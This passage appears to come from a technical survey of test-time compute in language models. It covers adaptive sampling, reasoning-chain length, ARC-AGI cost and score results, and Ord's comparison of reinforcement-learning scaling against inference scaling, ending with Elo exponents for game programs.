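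Methods that use equal compute can also differ in waiting time, because revisions have to run in order while independent attempts can run side by side. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that a single longer chain of thought used fewer tokens than voting, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Snell's (2026) dissertation, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, lists delay as one of the main limitations of test-time compute, along with repeated work on related questions.

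### Deciding how much to spend on each question

A practical system needs a cheap way to predict which questions will benefit from more attempts. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the number of votes b for each question that maximises

accuracy(b) − λ × cost(b)

The constant λ sets the penalty for using compute, and is adjusted until average compute use meets the budget. Easy and hopeless questions get one attempt each because more would add nothing, so the extra votes go to questions in between. Measuring accuracy(b) for a new question would use up the compute the method is meant to save, so a small classifier predicts the best b in one quick call from simple features such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty.

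With DeepSeek-V3 on MATH, this method got 57.5% right using an average of 2.7 answers per question. Allocating answers at random, with an average of 3.0 per question, got 53.4%. Always choosing the best b would have got 58.6%, so the classifier captured most of the possible gain.

A system can also adjust how much compute it uses as it works. The simplest rule, adaptive consistency, generates answers one at a time and stops when the leading answer is very likely to stay ahead. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the coding agent Claude Code to look for a better rule. Their framework, AutoTTS, stores 128 chains of thought per problem in advance, with the answer the model would give after every 500 tokens. The agent can test a rule by replaying the stored chains without running the language model again. Over five rounds, it wrote rules, studied where they had wasted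 compute, and revised them. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

The resulting rule tracks a moving average of the confidence in the leading answer and stops only when that average is high and not falling. It starts new chains when confidence stalls and holds back from starting more when confidence rises quickly. It gives extra tokens to chains that agree with the leading answer and abandons a chain only after it has disagreed for several rounds in a row.

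The table gives averages for four small Qwen3 models on two mathematics competitions that the agent had not used in its search.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 64 answers | 45.2% | 1,083,000 |
| Adaptive consistency | 45.2% | 507,000 |
| AutoTTS, low-budget setting | 45.3% | 331,000 |

AutoTTS used about 70% fewer tokens than the 64-answer vote, but the older hand-written rule already saved 53%. Average accuracy was equal, but it rose by 4.3 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points for the other three. Both rules mainly reduce the tokens needed for voting, so they do little for problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

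### Proof checkers as exact rules

Formal mathematics avoids the selection problem. A model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every inference. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers as oracle verifiers because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the system can try again. Accuracy therefore equals coverage, as long as the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

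Proof checking in Lean is the closest that language models come to the exact rules of a board game. In both cases the final result can be checked with certainty, but the system still has to estimate which positions or partial proofs are worth pursuing. Lean helps by reporting errors and the goals that remain to be proved.

*VERITAS* (2026) uses this feedback to guide a proof search on theorems that a single model call failed to prove. After about ten calls to Lean per theorem, it had proved more theorems than two simpler methods, and it kept finding proofs as their totals levelled off. A full run on 244 theorems cost $1.44 with one model and $2.25 with another. *ProofEvolve* (2026) tested five open-weight models with increasing limits on computation and time, and the number of theorems they proved rose with each increase.

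Returns can diminish even with a perfect checker. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) notes that AxProverBase, a simple system that repeatedly revises its proofs, gained less from later rounds than from earlier ones. It also says that earlier work had not tested whether repairing a failed proof is a better use of a fixed budget than starting again. The rate of return is hard to compare between systems because, according to *h1* (2026), researchers have rarely tested them with equal test-time compute. That paper instead counts the problems each system can prove within a given cost per problem.

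## Reasoning models: longer chains of thought

A reasoning model can use extra compute within a single attempt by writing a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning trains it to use that text well. This approach doesn't need voting or a verifier, although a system can add them. Most leading language models now work this way, and many let the user choose roughly how much the model reasons.

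### What the extra tokens do

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before choosing the next token. A chain of thought gets around this limit by letting the model write down intermediate results and use them later. To add 17, 48, 96 and 33, it can write 65, then 161, then 194, adding only two numbers at each step.

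A long chain also gives the model a chance to catch its own errors. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, reports that the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one failed. Developers don't have to demonstrate these behaviors. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-R1, an early open-weight reasoning model, learned to backtrack and correct itself even though its developers rewarded only a correct final answer in the right format.

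Backtracking makes a chain of thought resemble a search. But while a chess program that abandons a move returns to the position before it, a language model that abandons an idea still has it in the text, where it takes up compute and can influence what the model writes next.

Each new token also has to attend to all the earlier ones, so long chains cost more per token. Using the rules of thumb from the first section, and leaving out the prompt, a chain of T tokens takes about

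2N × T × (1 + T/(24 × width)) FLOP

In a model with a width of 4,096, attention adds 10% to the compute for a 10,000-token chain and 51% for a 50,000-token one. Lengthening the chain from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore multiplies the total compute by 2.7. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less compute, so the factor varies.

The model ends its own chain of thought, so training determines the usual length. A token budget sets a maximum, but models differ in how closely they follow it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) that Google's Gemini followed budgets only loosely, while Anthropic's Claude followed them more closely. An effort setting, such as "low" or "high", changes how much the model tends to reason, but it is less precise than a budget because the number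 of tokens still depends on the problem. Raschka counts five or six such settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

### The o1 charts

Two charts in OpenAI's September 2024 post drew wide attention to this kind of scaling. Both plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other varies test-time compute. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line in both.

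The compute axes on OpenAI's charts originally had no numbers. In a version published in 2025, OpenAI added relative values, which confirmed that each chart covers about a 100-fold range, but no absolute amounts. OpenAI didn't explain in the post how it made the model reason for more or less time. Neither chart has a curve for an older model or for voting. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage among other reasons, so outsiders could not see what the extra tokens contained.

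The post does give AIME scores for three models with one answer and with a vote among 64.

| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

One answer from o1 was far better than a vote among 64 answers from GPT-4o, which does not write long chains of thought. But o1 also had more training, and OpenAI did not disclose how many tokens each model used, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. In a test by ARC Prize, o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles and GPT-4o took 30 minutes, which gives some idea of the difference in compute.

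The gains also varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. A likely reason is that many physics questions require several steps of calculation, while biology questions depend more on facts, which longer reasoning cannot supply if the model never learned them.

### From 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute

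The test-time chart shows o1's AIME accuracy climbing from roughly 20% to 80% as compute increases 100-fold. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) reports about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. Ord describes this rate as common, especially on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning.

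Under this rule, accuracy in the middle of the range rises 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 9 points per doubling. The curve has to flatten soon after 80%. If it is logistic, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four.

| Compute relative to the 20% level | Odds of a correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
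| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

The same tenfold increase adds 30 points in the middle of this curve but only 4 at the end. A developer therefore needs to know where the model is on the curve to predict the gain from longer reasoning.

Ord drew the slope over published charts rather than fitting it statistically, and his examples come from only two companies. He also notes that the rule fails for some combinations of model, method and benchmark, which level off below 80% or have a different slope, usually a flatter one. The rule is best treated as a typical rate for a reasoning model partway up a suitable benchmark.

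### Score against cost on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks provide the longest public record of reasoning models' scores alongside their costs. In the first two versions, each task typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

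In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low-compute setting and about 88% at its high-compute setting. The high setting used about 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. At the typical rate in the table above, that much extra compute would have raised the score to nearly 99%. But the two settings differed mainly in the number of samples per task, which was 6 at the low setting and 1,024 at the high one. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of repeated sampling than about longer chains of thought.

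The cost of the high setting is uncertain because OpenAI had not published a price for the model. Ord put it at about $3,000 per task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3, while *ARC-AGI-2* gives about $20,000. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize did not know how much this helped.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored 60.8% at high effort for $0.50 per task, compared with about $200 for the preview's low setting. The o3-pro version cost more than eight times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower, at 59.3%.

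ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for these models, but scores have since risen steeply at no higher cost. The figures below come from ARC Prize's 2025 comparison, its *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, its posts on Claude Opus 4.8, and its GPT-6.2 Astra results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
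| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 16,000-token budget | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 64,000-token budget | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | $0.50 |

Spending per task stayed about the same or fell, so most of this improvement must have come from better models and cheaper tokens. In a January 2025 Forethought article, Ord estimated that a thousandfold fall in cost would take about five years at past rates. Less than a year and a half later, Opus 4.8 matched the o3 preview's 88% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per task.

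Dollars are a reasonable stand-in for compute when comparing settings of one model, since each token has the same price. They are less reliable for comparing different models, because companies set and change their own prices. For example, OpenAI's standard token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra are 20% lower than those for its predecessor.

### What higher effort settings buy

ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8 at four effort settings.

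| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | – | – |

(At max effort, requests timed out before the model could finish ARC-AGI-2.)

Most of the gain came from the step from low to medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2, that step added more than nine points for 42% more money, about twice Ord's typical rate. The next step added less than half a point. On ARC-AGI-1, max effort cost more than twice as much as high effort and added half a point, a difference that could easily be noise because the test set has only 100 tasks.

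Later models show a similar flattening at the highest effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort, and that its ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 88.3% at high effort to 90.4% at max. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, led a broad index of benchmarks at max effort but tied with its rivals one setting lower.

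Scores sometimes plateau because of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same top score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%, for ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026. When so many different models stop at the same score, the remaining tasks are probably unusually hard or flawed, and the benchmark can no longer show whether more reasoning helps.

Other plateaus move as models improve. Ruiloba Portilla found in August 2026 that scores level off in every release period, but the most useful token budget has generally grown. The point where current models level off is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning the next generation will be able to use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes that individual models' curves typically level off as reasoning time increases.

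### Effort in tasks with many steps

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. Players score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six effort settings and two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

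| Effort | Standard setup | Total cost | Provider's setup | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Higher effort settings usually cost less in total here, probably because a model that plans each move carefully needs fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model. In a task like this, the effort setting controls the reasoning at each step, but the total compute also depends on how well the model plays. Because poor play raises the cost, a chart of score against total cost would make spending more appear to lower the score.

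Keeping the earlier reasoning made more difference than any effort setting. The model scored 96.7% in the provider's setup with no extra reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at max effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its context. A model that discards its intermediate results after every turn has to use compute to work them out again.

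### Harder problems draw longer answers

Benchmarks mix many kinds of problems, which makes it hard to see how difficulty affects the length of a chain of thought. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) used simple tasks whose size they could control. The models had to add n numbers, check whether n brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of n binary digits had an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list of n numbers.

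They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. DeepSeek made these by training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each model attempted 100 problems of each kind at each of 12 sizes, from n = 2 to n = 500. The probability of success followed

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p_0 is the success rate the curve implies for a problem of size zero, and p_∞ is the rate it approaches for very large problems. On a yes-or-no question, p_∞ can be about 50%. The constant ν measures how large a problem the model can handle before its success rate drops substantially.

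For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If success falls exponentially from 100% towards zero, the smallest model would correctly add 100 numbers 2% of the time and the largest 76% of the time. We would expect an exponential decline if a model had the same small chance of an uncorrected mistake at every number. The smallest model would then make such a mistake about once in 26 numbers and the largest about once in 364.

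Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6 for addition. Larger models could therefore solve larger problems, but the solvable problem size grew more slowly than the model size. The best estimates for all four tasks followed this pattern.

The length of correct answers grew as a power law in problem size. When the task was to find an item in a list, doubling the list's length made the output 1.43 to 1.48 times as long. Larger models did not give systematically shorter answers. Since compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the largest model used about 47 times as much compute as the smallest for a correct answer of the same length.

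These results come from one family of models and four simple tasks, so they may not hold for other models or tasks. Some models in the family are built on Qwen and others on Llama, which could hide a small effect of model size.

Token use has fallen between some generations of models. Ord estimates that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on two benchmarks. According to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on a test of professional work while generating 22% fewer tokens. Laber and colleagues found no such improvement as model size increased, and suggest that one reason is that current training methods do not explicitly reward short answers. If so, better training may shorten chains of thought even though increasing model size does not.

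### When longer reasoning is worse

Laber and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems either fell as chains grew longer or rose and then fell. Researchers use "overthinking" for reasoning past the best length and "underthinking" for stopping short of it. But a link between long chains and wrong answers does not show that length causes the errors.

Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95% right, and 20,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its long answers are wrong far more often, yet limiting it to 2,000 tokens on the hard problems might reduce its success rate on them to 10%. In the addition results, larger problems likewise produced both longer answers and more failures.

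Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes the difference in difficulty. However, an attempt that contains a mistake may run longer while the model looks for it, so the error could be causing the extra length. A better test is to change the budget or effort setting and measure accuracy on the same problems. Even this can mislead if a tight limit cuts off chains before they reach an answer, because a longer budget can then raise accuracy just by letting the model finish.

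*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) found tasks on which larger reasoning budgets lowered accuracy. In one, the question was essentially how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or code added. Claude models were more distracted by these additions the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better, but when a question resembled a familiar problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution. On a prediction task, longer reasoning led models to abandon sensible assumptions in favour of misleading correlations.

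These experiments are good evidence that longer reasoning can cause errors. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to bring out the effect.

Current models still sometimes do worse with more reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. In the ARC Prize data, the largest drop is between no reasoning effort and low effort, where GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup fell from 35.2% to 17.5%. ARC Prize does not explain the drop. In the provider's setup, the model scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max, a difference that could be chance.

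Gains on some tasks can be offset by losses on others. On 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Claude Opus 5 at max effort solved eight that it had failed at high effort, but failed three that it had solved at high effort. If the effort setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Repeated runs could show whether the three losses were due to chance or overthinking. The puzzles lack the planted distractions that caused trouble for models in 2025, so good ARC-AGI scores do not show whether newer models have overcome that weakness.

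## How much of the gain is training and how much is thinking time

A reasoning model has had more training than the base model its developer started with, mainly reinforcement learning, and it writes far more before it answers. Benchmark scores usually show the combined gain from both. The distinction matters because only the longer chains of thought add to the compute needed for every answer.

### Comparing models at equal length

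To separate the two effects, researchers can run the reasoning model at several output lengths and plot its accuracy against the number of tokens it writes. They can then use the curve to estimate its score when it writes as little as the base model. The difference between that estimate and the base model's actual score is the gain from training when both models write the same amount. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning chains.

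Ord applied this method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He assumed that Anthropic had built the model from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
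| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The reasoning model's chains of thought were up to 30 times as long as the base model's on MATH and more than 10 times as long on GPQA Diamond. On the practice exam, the base model scored so close to zero that a straight trend line is doubtful. When Ord used S-curves instead, he found that training still accounted for much less of the gain than thinking time did.

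Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had attributed about half of the gain to training. They compared the base model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode turned off. Even then, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so their figure for training included some benefit from longer output.

Public models can also differ in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning. Ord replies that any other improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make the training gain look too large, so the true share of the gain from longer chains would be even higher. This is right for improvements that help equally at every length. However, a better base model might make better use of long chains, and Ord's method would count that improvement as a gain from length.

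The split also depends on which change is counted first. If Sonnet 3.6 would have gained only 5 points on MATH from writing 30 times as much, counting length first would credit 5 points to longer chains and 29 to training. Ord agrees that training taught the model to use long chains productively, so his figures are better read as a measure of how much of the gain users must keep paying for than of what caused it.

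### The 10,000-to-100 ratio

Ord then compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts to see how quickly more reinforcement learning improves a model that already reasons. On AIME, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute.

The slope for reinforcement-learning compute is about half the slope for test-time compute, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Reinforcement-learning compute would have to rise 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold rise in test-time compute. In general, matching a k-fold increase in test-time compute takes about k² times the reinforcement-learning compute, so ten times the reinforcement-learning compute gives the same gain as generating about three times as many tokens.

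A chart from the launch of o3 extends the training curve. It covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Over all four, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 on the o1 chart.

Small differences in slope matter because they change an exponent. If the curves are straight, raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute at the o1 chart's rate and 7,400 times at the o3 chart's. If the curves are logistic, it takes about 11,000 times and 4,500 times. Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore a reasonable round number for these charts, but the charts cover only one company's models and one kind of exam.

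Ord checked the ratio by comparing models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores, as the ratio predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond.

The second comparison is weaker evidence because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement-learning compute and could say only that the saving would be consistent with another tenfold increase. Other improvements may have contributed to both savings. If so, reinforcement learning alone saved less than the charts suggest, and its returns are even lower than Ord estimates.

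One possible reason for the shallower slope is that chains of thought often get longer during reinforcement learning. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with chains of constant length.

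Ord also points out that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, the initial training to predict text. But a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve to the right, not make it flatter.

The low returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing that compute tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart xAI presented in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point.

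### Thin data and better training methods

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought. It also agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, adding test-time compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But it calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the slopes come from a few points on charts that leave out important details.

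Ord lacks data from other companies, but he argues that their reinforcement learning probably does not scale much better than OpenAI's, since their models perform about as well. This is weak support, because companies can reach similar scores with different amounts of compute.

The slope may also have improved since o1. Epoch AI notes that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. If OpenAI doubled the slope on the o1 chart, 100 times the reinforcement learning would help about as much as 100 times the test-time compute, and the disadvantage Ord describes would disappear. But the ScaleRL experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, so they show only that the slope depends heavily on the method.

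They also produced a differently shaped curve. With ScaleRL's fitted steepness of about 2, tripling the compute is enough to go from a quarter to three-quarters of the total gain. The curve then levels off, with an 8-billion-parameter model solving about 61% of held-out mathematics problems. The o1 and o3 charts show slower but steadier progress over several orders of magnitude of compute.

Khatri and colleagues raised this ceiling by increasing the limit on chain length during training from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final score. This supports Ord's view that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

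The return to reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games written as text, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Over the range tested, the share of puzzles solved followed

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log10(C/C_ref)

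where C is the reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and f is a fitted function. The slope g was higher for models that had seen more pretraining tokens and, to a lesser extent, for larger models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern with pretraining tokens.

A slope measured on o1 therefore may not apply to a model with a different base. The fitted law also implies that the best share of training compute for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% to 28% in the range studied. The chess models were tiny by current standards, but this result does not suggest that reinforcement learning becomes a worse use of training compute as budgets grow.

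Forecasts for language models have mostly covered small increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted the second half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from the first half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* extended two runs to nearly twice their original compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed close to a straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened. In video games, forecasts have worked over larger increases in compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that Elo rose by 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in training compute.

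### Can thinking time replace the training?

Critics of Ord's argument doubt that a base model given 100 times the test-time compute would match a reasoning model, though this might seem to follow if 10,000 times the reinforcement learning only has the same effect as 100 times the test-time compute. OpenAI's o1 results support the critics. On AIME, a vote among 64 GPT-4o answers scored far below a single answer from o1.

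A base model can solve many more problems if it gets many attempts and a perfect checker picks out the correct answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that a 14-billion-parameter base model solved 3.8% of problems in the puzzle task BoxNet with one attempt and 34.0% with 1,024. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 9.9% and 51.0%. The base model with 1,024 attempts and a checker therefore beat the trained model with one attempt, but it remained well behind when both had 1,024.

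Ord's ratio compares two slopes for models that can already reason at length. It does not imply that the base model would catch up, because much of the first gain from reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to reason at length. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models perform some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of test-time compute.

Another objection is that developers can turn thinking time into training. AlphaZero's network learns from the moves its search finds, so it can later choose good moves with less search. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) similarly describes test-time search and further training of language models as two ways to get the same result, using compute either on each question or once in advance.

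Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has taken other systems beyond human ability, but argues that it scales poorly in language models. His training slope includes some of the AlphaZero effect, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat its successful attempts. The slope leaves out other uses of those attempts, such as training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning. The same ability then takes less compute to use, and developers don't have to repeat the original reinforcement learning.

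### Newer models at fixed budgets

Later work has neither confirmed nor refuted the 10,000-to-100 ratio. No public experiment seems to have tested it directly, which would require varying both reinforcement learning compute and test-time compute over several orders of magnitude for the same model. But experiments at fixed token budgets show that a single ratio cannot describe every model.

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave three small reasoning models further reinforcement learning with a strict limit on the length of each attempt, then tested them on AIME with various token budgets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B before and after training with an 8,000-token limit.

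| Token budget | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | +22 |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41 |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22 |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | −9 |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22 |

The measured benefit of training therefore depends on the budget, and here it becomes negative at large budgets. All 18 main mathematics training runs, across the three models, showed this reversal. Attempts that hit the limit without an answer earned no reward, so the models learned to write short chains of thought and gained almost nothing from larger budgets. Making a trained Qwen model continue after it had finished did not restore the lost accuracy.

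Some of the gain at small budgets came from finishing in time. With 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen model never finished an AIME solution. Making it stop and answer raised its accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond. Training with a 4,000-token limit raised its AIME accuracy at that budget by 34.8 points, so about a quarter of that gain was available without any training.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, give a formula for this effect:

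accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished chains) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of unfinished chains)

F is the share of reasoning chains that finish within the token budget. If 30% finish and 90% of those are right, while 5% of the unfinished ones produce a right answer, accuracy is 30.5%. A model that answers immediately with 60% accuracy would score much higher, even if the reasoning model would win with a larger budget. In tests of Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH, turning thinking off gave equal or better results at every budget up to 2,048 tokens. On harder tasks, thinking needed a larger budget before it improved results.

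Reinforcement learning can also reduce the thinking a model needs. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, training with the 8,000-token limit cut the average length of Qwen's answers from 38,300 tokens to 8,300, while accuracy at the largest budget fell by only one point. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training a much larger model with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its solutions again to improve further. Meta gives no token counts, but the pattern shows that gains from reinforcement learning do not always require longer chains of thought.

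Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 reached about the same score in December 2025 with about 5 million tokens. If reinforcement learning were the only difference between the models and Ord's ratio held, GPT-5.2 would have needed about 74 times as much of it as o4-mini. The models probably differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether the ratio is right.

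## Comparing the slopes of games and language models

Researchers usually report the gain from extra thinking time in Elo for games and in percentage points for language models. Both can be converted to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, reasoning models improve faster with extra thinking time than the strongest chess engines do, and more slowly than weaker game programs, though the comparison is rough.

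### One exponent for both

By the Elo formula, a player rated D points above its opponent has odds of 10^(D/400), so 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, the odds against a fixed opponent are proportional to compute^b, where

b = (Elo per tenfold compute) / 400

Neumann and Gros likewise describe a straight Elo line as a power law in playing strength. The exponent b is the α in their formula for AlphaZero players. When b = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds.

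On a benchmark, the odds of a correct answer can be calculated directly from the accuracy. Reasoning models often improve from 20% to 80% accuracy with 100 times the test-time compute. The odds rise from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, so the exponent b is log10(16)/2, or about 0.60. A game program with the same exponent would gain 241 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or 72 per doubling.

Two of Jones's results together give a slope for search in Hex. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 500 Elo, and it replaces about a 15-fold increase in search. A 15-fold increase in search should therefore also add 500 Elo, which is 500/log10(15), or about 425 Elo per tenfold increase in search. This estimate applies only to the steep middle of his S-curves.

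The exponents below are our own arithmetic from the published gains.

| System | What increases | Elo per doubling | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training compute | 151 | 1.25 |
| Komodo 9.3, shortest games | Thinking time | 144 | 1.20 |
| Braun's chess system, 100 to 1,000 searches | Search | 141 | 1.17 |
| Hex | Search | 128 | 1.06 |
| Reasoning models, 20% to 80% | Test-time compute | 72 | 0.60 |
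| Komodo 9.3, longest games | Thinking time | 51 | 0.42 |
| Braun's chess system, 10,000 to 100,000 searches | Search | 41 | 0.34 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5, 8 to 16 seconds per move | Thinking time | 34 | 0.28 |

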